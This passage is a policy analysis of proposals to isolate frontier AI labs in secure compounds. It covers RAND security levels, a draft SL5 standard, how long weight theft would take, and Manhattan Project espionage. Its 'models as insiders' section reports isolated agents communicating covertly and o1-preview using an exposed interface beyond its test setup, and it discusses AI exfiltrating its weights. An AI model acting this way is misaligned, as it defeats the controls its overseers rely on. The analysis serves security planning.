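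The laboratory's copy of the model is isolated, so the laboratory can put nuclear weapons data into it without sending that data to a company's servers. But OpenAI still has the original weights, the training code and the people who wrote it, and a spy who wants the model can look for it there. For the same reason, isolating a copy provides little evidence about whether a company could develop new models without a connection to the outside.

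In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several companies and to narrow the gap between the models available to the public and those available to government staff. This depends on companies continuing to build the models outside government.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. This is the government's most prominent use of the Manhattan Project's name, but the program looks very little like a closed compound.

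The department announced the first 278 projects on July 22, 2026, chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the department's announcement and list of awards. In all, 342 institutions are taking part. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime site, leads nine projects and participates in 32.

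The teams will use AI to study subjects such as fusion energy, new materials and neutrinos. They get AI models, software for running AI agents and time on the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department hopes to double the productivity and influence of American science and engineering within ten years. Only one project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, has second-stage funding so far. It has $60 million over three years to try to design, build and operate nuclear reactors with AI's help.

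Genesis is spread across 342 institutions, which would make a secret hard to protect. It can be this open because most of the work applies AI to scientific problems instead of trying to build the most capable AI. Its researchers stay at their own universities and laboratories, and the teams compete. First-stage projects last nine months, and Oak Ridge's director expects only about a tenth of them to reach the second stage. Some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research.

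The White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, and the Energy Department has secured pledges worth more than $800 million from its partners, including $40 million in cloud and AI computing credits from Microsoft. Some of the work may become secret, because in the June memorandum Trump told the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security, with help from private companies.

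### Would the government take over the companies?

On the day he signed the memorandum, Trump also spoke in favor of partial public ownership of AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic stayed out of the plan.

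A wealth fund would mainly share out profits. A minority shareholder can't normally decide where a company's researchers work or whether its computers are online, so the government would need some other power to create a compound even if it got the shares. Trump's remarks still alarmed opponents of state control. Three days later, Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or government ownership, and that the United States should reject them for AI.

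Trump has not been consistent. In September, when he renamed the technology, he praised AI companies for signing a "morally binding" agreement to regulate themselves, according to a Deadline headline that Political Wire reproduced. An agreement that binds companies only morally is far from nationalization.

The obvious tool for a president who wanted to compel companies by law would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It gave the president power to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. The DX rating the commission requested comes from this power. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used another part of the act to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

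The Defense Production Act is much less useful for moving a laboratory. Its power to prioritize government orders expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to make a researcher take a job at a compound. Lawyers also disagree about whether the government could use the act to make a company supply a product it doesn't already sell. That question became practical in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on military uses of its models.

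Outright seizure would be harder still. The 1950 act originally allowed the government to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to put frontier developers under one management would probably need either a new law or the companies' agreement. Aschenbrenner seems to have expected the companies to agree under heavy pressure.

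So far the administration has relied on its power as a customer, so a company willing to lose the government's business can refuse its terms. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with temporary exceptions where national security requires them.

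Cooperation on security is voluntary. Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies, in which the government might share intelligence, help vet staff and improve data center security. Three days earlier, he had signed an order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Under the order, the government encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day review before release, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

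These partnerships would bring the NSA and other agencies closer to the researchers than anything else the government has done. If a company accepted everything offered, officials could help vet its employees and guard its buildings. But the company would still decide whom to hire, and it could end the arrangement.

### Which of the five measures are policy?

The government has partly adopted only one of the five measures, state funding. It pays for AI in science and for the AI its own agencies use, but Congress has not created the program to reach AGI that the commission recommended.

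The government has not merged any of the leading developers, and current policy favors competition among them. In the June memorandum, Trump complained that earlier administrations had become dependent on single vendors, and he told agencies to buy from several.

The government has not relocated researchers either. Trump ordered officials to start building a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside the government, but these experts would help agencies as needed, which doesn't require them to move to a site.

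The government already uses AI at guarded sites and on air-gapped networks, and the administration wants more of both. It has not moved a frontier developer's research staff, newest model weights and computers for experiments into such a site. A company can therefore sell a model for use on a classified network in New Mexico while its researchers design the next one in an ordinary office in California.

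Some planning may be secret. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex, and an agency could study something like LaHood's hypothetical initiative without telling the public. An operating compound would be much harder to hide, because several hundred well-known researchers would have to leave their jobs or stop coming to their offices.

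## What would isolation protect, and how far can AI work be cut off from outside?

The proposals for a closed compound list four threats: theft of model weights, theft of algorithmic secrets, sabotage and eavesdropping. Fences, guards and air gaps each help against some of these threats but do little against others.

### Four threats and what stops them

Isolation works best against theft of model weights. The weights are large files that few people need to read directly, so a developer can keep every copy on a small number of guarded machines. An air gap stops a thief from copying them over the internet, and searches at the door and disabled USB ports make it hard to carry them out on a drive.

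*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways of stealing algorithmic secrets. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference or one recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A visitor might also read a secret off a screen. An air gap doesn't prevent any of this. A developer would need compartmentalization and some control over where staff go and whom they meet.

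Saboteurs can attack an AI project over a network, through tampered components or training data, or with a bomb. An air gap blocks network attacks, but imperfectly. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, got into a plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A compound needs trusted suppliers, screened data and physical defenses to guard against the other kinds of attack. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon whose weights contained a Chinese or Russian backdoor, a hidden means of control, introduced through the training data.

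Eavesdroppers can listen to people with laser microphones and spy on computers through the radio waves, sound and vibration they give off. Thick walls, metal shielding and distance from the public defend against this, whether or not the computers are online.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defined a security level for each class.

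| Level | Attackers it should withstand | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
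| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the criminal groups in the same row, but they already have access. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful of targets. Most of the proposals assume that superintelligence would be a top-priority target.

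Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL5, a developer isolates the network, supervises everyone who goes near the machines, and regularly inspects the devices there. Hardware and software come only from the developer or from extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical system fails, technicians have to leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to find the fault. An attacker should have to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4.

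Even then, the definition requires only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, who agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever do much to hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed judgment about what might work, and nobody had tested it against the attackers it is meant to stop.

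### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, is the newest attempt to turn SL5 into a building plan. It comes from members of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

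It describes one isolated network inside another. Researchers work on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", groups of computers that hold the weights and do all the work that needs direct access to them, including training. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment freely there. Experiments that don't need the weights run on the outer network under looser rules.

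Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and staff have to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large to send at that speed. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and their walls muffle sound. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

These measures do not require a remote site. The outer network can include offices in San Francisco, provided they meet the same building rules and connect to the data centers over encrypted lines. Each line would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one supplier's device has a flaw.

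The Harrises rejected such lines as too easy to attack, while Thiergart and colleagues list the lines' security as an open question. If nobody can secure them, researchers will have to work at the same site as the computers, and a developer will have to train each model in one place or carry data between sites on drives. Most of the technical case for relocating researchers depends on whether the lines can be secured, and public evidence doesn't settle that.

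The companies were far from SL5 in May 2025. They hadn't published their levels, but Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-leader, gave a personal estimate in *Security* that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. A security expert who works with the companies told the Harrises that reaching SL4 alone would take at least 18 months to two years. The task force has since begun building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training program.

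In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level faster. Nevo was the lead author of the RAND study that defined the levels.

### How long a theft would take

Weights are slow to move because there are so many of them. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at one byte per parameter. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second could copy it in about 4.4 hours. A ten-megabit link, which is a hundred times slower, would take about 18.5 days.

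A narrow link therefore delays theft, which helps only if someone is watching the link. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to blend in with normal traffic, could still finish in about six months. Storing each number less precisely, in half a byte, would halve all these times with some loss of quality. Two terabytes also fit on a pocket-sized drive, so limiting the link is useless without searches at the door.

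A connection of ten megabits a second is enough for some legitimate work, since it can carry about 200,000 words of plain text every second, far more than a research staff could read. But AI agents produce much more text than people do, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need large amounts of data from it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing most of that data inside the enclave and sending out only the results. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

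Limiting network speed protects model weights far better than it protects a secret that someone can explain aloud. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, or roughly nine kilobytes of text, which the ten-megabit link could carry in less than a hundredth of a second. If engineers slowed the link to 1,000 bits a second, the weights would take about 500 years to copy, but the text would take only 72 seconds. A researcher could also remember the secret and walk out of the compound.

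Current and former researchers told the Harrises that some individual methods could each let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such a method to another in ten minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a tenfold saving would take a little over two years of ordinary progress. A rival who stole such a method would still need chips and skilled engineers to use it, and might have found it independently in that time.

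### Why secrets lead toward a closed town

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what each of the five levels would mean for algorithmic secrets. Their top level looks much more like a wartime closed city than the draft standard does. Researchers would work on the most sensitive methods only in approved places, never at home. They would face travel restrictions and might live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and each compartment might buy its equipment through a separate channel. The study describes these measures but does not recommend them.

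The strict compartments are the opposite of the open discussion that Oppenheimer obtained at Los Alamos. AI researchers also need to combine ideas from different areas, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on belonging to two compartments particularly challenging. Thiergart expected extreme compartmentalization to reduce developers' productivity too much. A compound could instead allow open discussion, as Los Alamos did, but then a single spy or defector could leak nearly everything, a problem Los Alamos had with its spies.

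Whether isolation is worthwhile depends partly on how long secret methods give a developer an advantage. Some do so for only a few weeks, because others find them independently or something better replaces them. Moving a few hundred people and restricting their lives to protect such methods makes little sense. It makes more sense if a few methods stay valuable for years, but a developer may not be able to tell in advance which ones will.

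### What frontier work takes in from outside

Isolation also has to let things in. AI development uses data, software, spare parts, practice tasks and users' reactions from outside.

Training data is fairly easy to bring in. A developer can copy a large collection of text once and add to it later by carrying in drives. RAND cites a rumor that the training data for GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, came to more than ten terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary drives. Video takes up far more space, but it can also be brought in on drives by truck.

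The hard part of importing outside data is checking that nobody has planted anything in it. Under the draft standard, all outside data would first go to a separate staging area, where software would check it and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A slow, careful import process would at least give an attacker fewer chances.

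To move fast, frontier developers rely heavily on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. A cybersecurity specialist told the Harrises that intruders had compromised libraries the leading companies use. Because open-source software is easy to copy, a compound could keep an approved copy of each package and update it by hand. This would keep out malicious code added later, but existing flaws would remain until staff brought in the fixes. The military already keeps lists of approved software, and the Harrises would like to extend them to AI tools and speed up approval.

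Researchers would also lose access to the internet, where they read papers and look up error messages. A compound can give them a second computer, in a separate room, that is online but has no connection to the protected network. They could then return and use what they had learned, or retype it on the protected network.

Developers train and test AI agents in environments such as software projects and imitation websites. They can copy or build these inside the compound, but not the live web, where pages change and other people respond. An agent inside would have to do without the live web, or the developer could run live tests elsewhere with an older model whose weights need less protection.

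Users are the hardest to replace. A developer can bring in records of how customers used an earlier model, and employees can test the new one. But a few hundred researchers won't ask the same questions as millions of strangers, or find as many of the model's faults. The developer could do without those users for a while, but would discover some problems only after release.

Chips, power supplies and cooling equipment fail, so new parts and outside technicians have to come in regularly. Under the draft standard, an authorized employee would escort each technician and log everything they did. A broken drive that has held model weights can't go back to the manufacturer.

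### Chinese-made parts

An air gap cannot remove the risks that come with new parts. The Harrises report that the vast majority of transformer substations, which adapt grid power for a data center, contain Chinese-made components that a saboteur could exploit. Generators, backup power supplies and copper cables also depend on Chinese manufacturers. China could build something harmful into a part or deliver it late. The Harrises expect unexplained delays in shipments to American AI projects as China diverts equipment to its own.

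The Harrises' most detailed example is the baseboard management controller, a chip in almost every server that acts as a small separate computer and monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It works even when the server is off, and it can read the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of these chips. The Harrises don't show that anyone has tampered with them, but they expect Chinese intelligence to try.

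A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only guaranteed defense was to control every step from the mine to the installation of the finished part. No compound could do that soon, since moving even part of the supply chain to the United States or its allies would take years. Thiergart and colleagues propose less demanding measures, such as using several suppliers where possible, testing a sample of new AI chips and X-raying critical components. The Harrises think inspection helps but can't catch everything when the attacker controls much of the manufacturing.

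An air gap protects better against tampered hardware that steals secrets than against tampered hardware that sabotages the work. A part that has to receive orders or send out data over the internet can't do so in a compound with no connection, but a part that breaks on a set date or slightly corrupts calculations doesn't need one.

### Emissions

Security agencies use the code name TEMPEST for spying on the signals that equipment gives off, and for the defenses against it. The usual view is that these signals carry too little information to reveal terabytes of weights, but could reveal the key that decrypts the weights, which is often only 32 bytes long.

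The Harrises think some states may even be able to steal weights directly this way. They blacked out most of their evidence, but they describe a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model, meaning how its parts fit together, from only the power its hardware consumed. An architecture is a small amount of information, more like an algorithmic secret than a set of weights, so the demonstration does not show that anyone could copy a frontier model.

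Defenses include shielded rooms, fiber-optic cables in place of copper, and enough space between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. Builders have to plan these from the start, which is one reason the Harrises want new sites. Another reason is that a spy in a city can disguise surveillance as ordinary business.

Experts disagree about whether so much protection is worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity who questioned the need for shielding and soundproofing, or the cost, while most of those with a background in intelligence considered both measures essential. The intelligence veterans know more about what spies can do, but their evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check it.

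### Selling a model from behind an air gap

An air-gapped model can't serve online customers, so RAND exempted the copies that serve them from complete isolation. It also called for research into a specialized device that could hold the weights and run the model without letting anyone copy them. In 2025 Thiergart still listed whether anyone could run a finished model at SL5 as an open question.

The isolated network in the 2026 draft has no part that customers can reach, because its main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company will increasingly earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. If they are wrong, or if the change comes later than they expect, the company will need both customers and the air gap at the same time.

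A narrow link can't solve this. If a million customers were receiving answers at once, at 50 words a second each, the text alone would need 2.4 gigabits a second, and pictures and video would need much more. A thief who took over even the text link could copy the two-terabyte model in under two hours.

If a developer kept only its unreleased models inside, the compound would protect each set of weights only between training and release, which may be a few months. Delaying release would extend that protection, but the developer would earn nothing from the model in the meantime. Once a model is released, rivals can also train their own models on its answers without stealing anything.

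This compromise makes more sense for algorithmic secrets, which can stay inside the compound after the model leaves. Some would still leak, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them and outsiders can infer others from how the model behaves. For example, once people saw models that worked through a problem step by step before answering, they could try to build their own.

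### The models as insiders

A compound would also have to guard against the AI inside it, as it would against human insiders. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

Some of the defenses against spies would also apply to a model trying to copy its weights out of an enclave. The model would face the same narrow link as a human thief, and guards would have the same 18.5 days to notice. Under the draft standard, experiments run by AI models also stay outside the enclaves, away from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet added measures designed specifically for a model that works against its developers.

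AI tools can weaken compartmentalization unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's secrets when it answers another team's question. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit each compartment's assistant to that compartment's files, which would make it less useful for research that combines ideas from different compartments.

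Ordinary mistakes matter too. The Harrises describe a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to find a piece of text on another system, but a bug kept that system from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to get the text. An air gap around the whole site would have kept the model off the internet, but it wouldn't have closed the exposed interface.

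Even advocates of isolation expect it to contain a superintelligence only for a time. Thiergart said that nobody could contain such a system indefinitely, but strong barriers could stop it from copying itself out immediately and give people time to find better solutions. The Harrises also doubt that a superintelligence with its own goals would stay contained in the long run. Hogarth's island and Hammond's air-gapped data centers would face the same limit.

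## Did the closed cities keep their secrets?

At least four Soviet spies worked inside the guarded fence at Los Alamos during the war, and a fifth worked at Oak Ridge. General Groves's security staff listened to phone calls and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*. Arzamas-16 kept its secrets far better, largely because the whole Soviet Union was closed to foreign spies.

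### The five known sources

Klaus Fuchs was by far the most damaging of the Los Alamos spies, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer*. He was a German physicist and secret communist who had fled to Britain. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, took him into his research group at the University of Birmingham, according to Physics World. Fuchs was soon passing British atomic secrets to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In late 1943 Britain sent him to the United States with a group of its scientists. He worked on a method of enriching uranium in New York, then in the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

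Fuchs simply drove out through the gate with secret documents, including a scale drawing of the plutonium bomb, and handed them over on an empty street in the nearest town, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. His courier was Harry Gold, an American chemist. When Fuchs had no copy of a document, he wrote down the equations from memory. Codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by decoding a wartime Soviet cable that contained one of his reports, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. He confessed in January 1950.

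Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the project. He learned what it was for only when he reached Los Alamos. The historian John Earl Haynes recounts in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) that Hall, while on leave in the fall of 1944, went looking for Soviet intelligence officers and offered to help them. Hall described the plutonium bomb and ways of purifying plutonium. He used a different courier from Fuchs, so Gold could not identify him. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done but lacked the evidence for a trial. The public learned about him in 1995, when the government released the decoded cables.

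David Greenglass was a soldier and machinist at Los Alamos. He made models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium in the bomb. He gave the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Gold collected some of his material in Albuquerque and led the FBI to him in June 1950.

Oscar Seborer, another soldier, had studied electrical engineering. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in 1944, to Los Alamos, where he stayed until 1946. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced his case together from FBI files. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a New York lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg. Needleman told an FBI informant in 1955 that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". However, according to a 1947 Soviet intelligence message, Seborer's group had hardly been used, and what he gave away is still unknown.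 Seborer left the United States in 1951, three years before the FBI first heard of his spying.

George Koval was an American whose family had moved to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU recruited him and sent him back to the United States under his own name. The Army drafted him, trained him as an engineer because he scored well on technical tests, and happened to assign him to the Manhattan Project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio.

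After Koval died in 2006, Russia's defense ministry said that the first Soviet bomb's initiator, which releases the neutrons that start the chain reaction, was made to his specifications (Fortune, 2023). The ministry was honoring a hero at the time, so it may have exaggerated. It is also uncertain how his reports left Oak Ridge. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think these could have come from either Koval or Seborer. The FBI did not suspect Koval until years after he had left.

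### What the fence did and didn't do

All five men had permission to be where they were, and the Army had selected three of them. Guards and fences keep out strangers, but they do little to stop a physicist from passing on secrets when he drives to town on his day off or visits his family on leave.

Some secrets leaked without anyone entering a closed city. Russell McNutt, an engineer and communist, helped design Oak Ridge's huge K-25 uranium plant from a contractor's office in New York. Both Soviet intelligence and his employer wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort. An AI compound would also have outside contractors, and its designers would know its full layout.

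American counterintelligence did stop other suspects, mainly by watching Soviet officers and known communists. FBI agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, meeting Adams. The Army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him to rural Canada. In Berkeley, an FBI microphone in a communist organizer's house picked up the physicist Joseph Weinberg offering information. Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, lost his job after having lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat. Kamen later said they had only discussed nuclear medicine, and Haynes allows that this may be true. Officials acted on suspicion because they cared more about stopping leaks than winning convictions. All three cases were in cities, where the FBI could follow the Soviet side of the meeting.

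Isolation did have one clear benefit. When Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, he and his Soviet handlers lost touch for months, until he visited his sister. They didn't know where he had gone, and he didn't know whom to contact. A break like that could be valuable to a site that needs to protect something for only a few months.

After the war most of the spies went home. Soviet intelligence complained in 1947 that Hall, Greenglass and a source who was almost certainly Seborer had taken other jobs, which had badly reduced its supply of atomic secrets. Fuchs returned to Britain and kept passing on what he remembered, which closing a compound can't prevent.

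Long delays in discovering spies also make it hard to judge whether a site has kept its secrets. In 1948 an official could have said that Los Alamos had no known spies, because the ones who had worked there had not yet been discovered.

### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

In his memoir, Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could hear about problems from across the laboratory. Groves considered it a security risk but let it continue.

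Groves was stricter about keeping the sites separate. In the spring of 1943 he objected when Oppenheimer discussed plutonium production with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Edward Condon, a senior physicist and Oppenheimer's associate director, resigned after about six weeks at Los Alamos, before the laboratory was fully running. He complained that the security rules were hurting the work.

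Oppenheimer's policy of open discussion was probably most useful in the summer of 1944. Measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor would start fissioning too early in the planned gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of material into another. Within weeks, he reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This work required theorists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts who understood one another's problems. How much open discussion helped is a matter of judgment, because there was no compartmentalized version of Los Alamos to compare it with.

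The drawback was that a single spy could learn a great deal. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the country would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it", according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). Stricter rules would mainly have kept Fuchs from learning about other people's work. They would not have kept him away from implosion, because calculating how it worked was part of his job.

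Compartmentalization did not stop the less senior spies either. Greenglass was a machinist with no need to understand the whole bomb, and he passed on information about the part he made. Groves's rule did apply at Oak Ridge, but Koval worked there in radiation safety, a job that takes people into many buildings. Compartmentalization limits what each spy can give away, but a foreign service with several spies can combine what they report.

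The Soviet program went further than Groves in withholding information from its own scientists. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, received the stolen documents but could not tell most of his colleagues where he got his information. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that many assumed another secret Soviet team was working on the same problems, and that Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. His scientists therefore repeated work that others had already done.

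This separation once helped by accident. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. One Soviet group saw the material and another, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The American idea was unworkable, and Soviet scientists kept trying to make it work until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviets tested successfully in August 1953. An AI company that stole a rival's research plans might spend months on a method the rival was about to abandon.

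### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates fall between six months and two years:

| Source | Estimate | Whose spying |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | One to two years | Fuchs |
| Georgy Flerov, Soviet nuclear physicist | One or two years at most | Fuchs and other spies |
| Holloway, as reported in 1995 | Months or even years | Soviet spies in general |
| A recent estimate in History Today | Six months to two years | Fuchs |

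Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) describes the interview in which Flerov gave his figure. The other two figures come from Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) and History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists also did all the work independently.

The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because each depends on a guess about how fast the Soviets would have worked without spies, and some of the people guessing had an interest in the answer. Flerov, for example, had worked on the bomb and said little about the spies' role. In the 1990s Russian scientists and intelligence veterans argued bitterly over who deserved the credit.

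Before the Soviets had any plutonium to test, Fuchs told them that it tends to fission spontaneously. He also gave them a detailed bomb design, which Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton decided to copy because they were under pressure to be quick. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let them skip many laborious stages. The Soviets still had to check everything because they couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable, as Peierls explained in a review of Holloway's history for The New York Review of Books.

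Making the fissile material was the slowest part of the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, but the test took place on August 29, 1949. Problems shut the plutonium reactor for a year, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov said the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By that estimate, the uranium oxide may have saved the Soviets about as much time as Fuchs's spying did.

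### What secrecy achieved

Many scientists argued after Hiroshima that the only real secret had been whether a bomb could work, and that the United States had revealed it. Wellerstein contrasts this with the view of generals such as Groves, who wanted secrecy to delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive. By that standard, secrecy can be worthwhile even if the secrets eventually leak.

Germany learned little about the Allied bomb project. The 1941 British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Washington officially and Moscow through a spy, but it never reached Berlin. When Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's program, heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he at first refused to believe it. But even a stolen report might have changed nothing, because Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a major effort to build a bomb, and its program had perhaps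 1,000 people.

The Soviets had a detailed design of the bomb, but Holloway has seen no evidence that Soviet intelligence knew of the American plan to use it on Japan. Hiroshima surprised Stalin, who then attacked Japanese forces two days earlier than planned.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors not to mention atomic research, and nearly all complied. But in March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico published an article about a "forbidden city" there and named Oppenheimer as its head. The Army investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks during the war. Secrecy on that scale depended on wartime patriotism and on editors willing to cooperate. An AI compound would operate without a declared war or a national censor's office, and journalists already cover AI companies closely.

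### What the West learned about Arzamas-16

American intelligence knew very little about the Soviet bomb program in the late 1940s. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that it had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in. The Soviets arrested and shot almost all of them immediately, and the Americans did not trust the few who sent back information.

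The United States discovered the 1949 Soviet test by collecting radioactive debris from the air. Three days before President Truman announced the discovery, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, as Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. The Americans had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before its first test in 1953. Even Khariton's role as head of the weapons laboratory was unknown until the 1980s.

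American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet sites in 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. Their photographs could show a fence, a reactor building or a railroad spur, but not what scientists were discussing inside, and the same would be true of an AI compound.

The Soviet record is therefore evidence that isolation helps keep secrets, though a democracy can't easily copy the Soviet kind. Soviet scientists couldn't travel freely or meet foreigners without permission, and the secret police had a representative in every nuclear plant. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, relied on the skills of refugees, British scientists and large private contractors, which is how Fuchs got in.

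American secrecy also led officials to overestimate their lead over the Soviets. Groves told Congress in 1945 that another powerful country would need five to 20 years to build a bomb. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to make longer forecasts, while many outside physicists guessed about five years. Groves correctly expected his near-monopoly on uranium to slow the Soviets. He also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying but seems to have ignored it in his forecasts. Officials in a closed AI project could likewise overestimate their lead if they knew all about their own secrets but little about their rivals.

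### The 1940 halt in publication

Atomic physicists began keeping secrets before the Army was involved. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In 1940 American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back sensitive papers, and new fission research soon disappeared from the journals.

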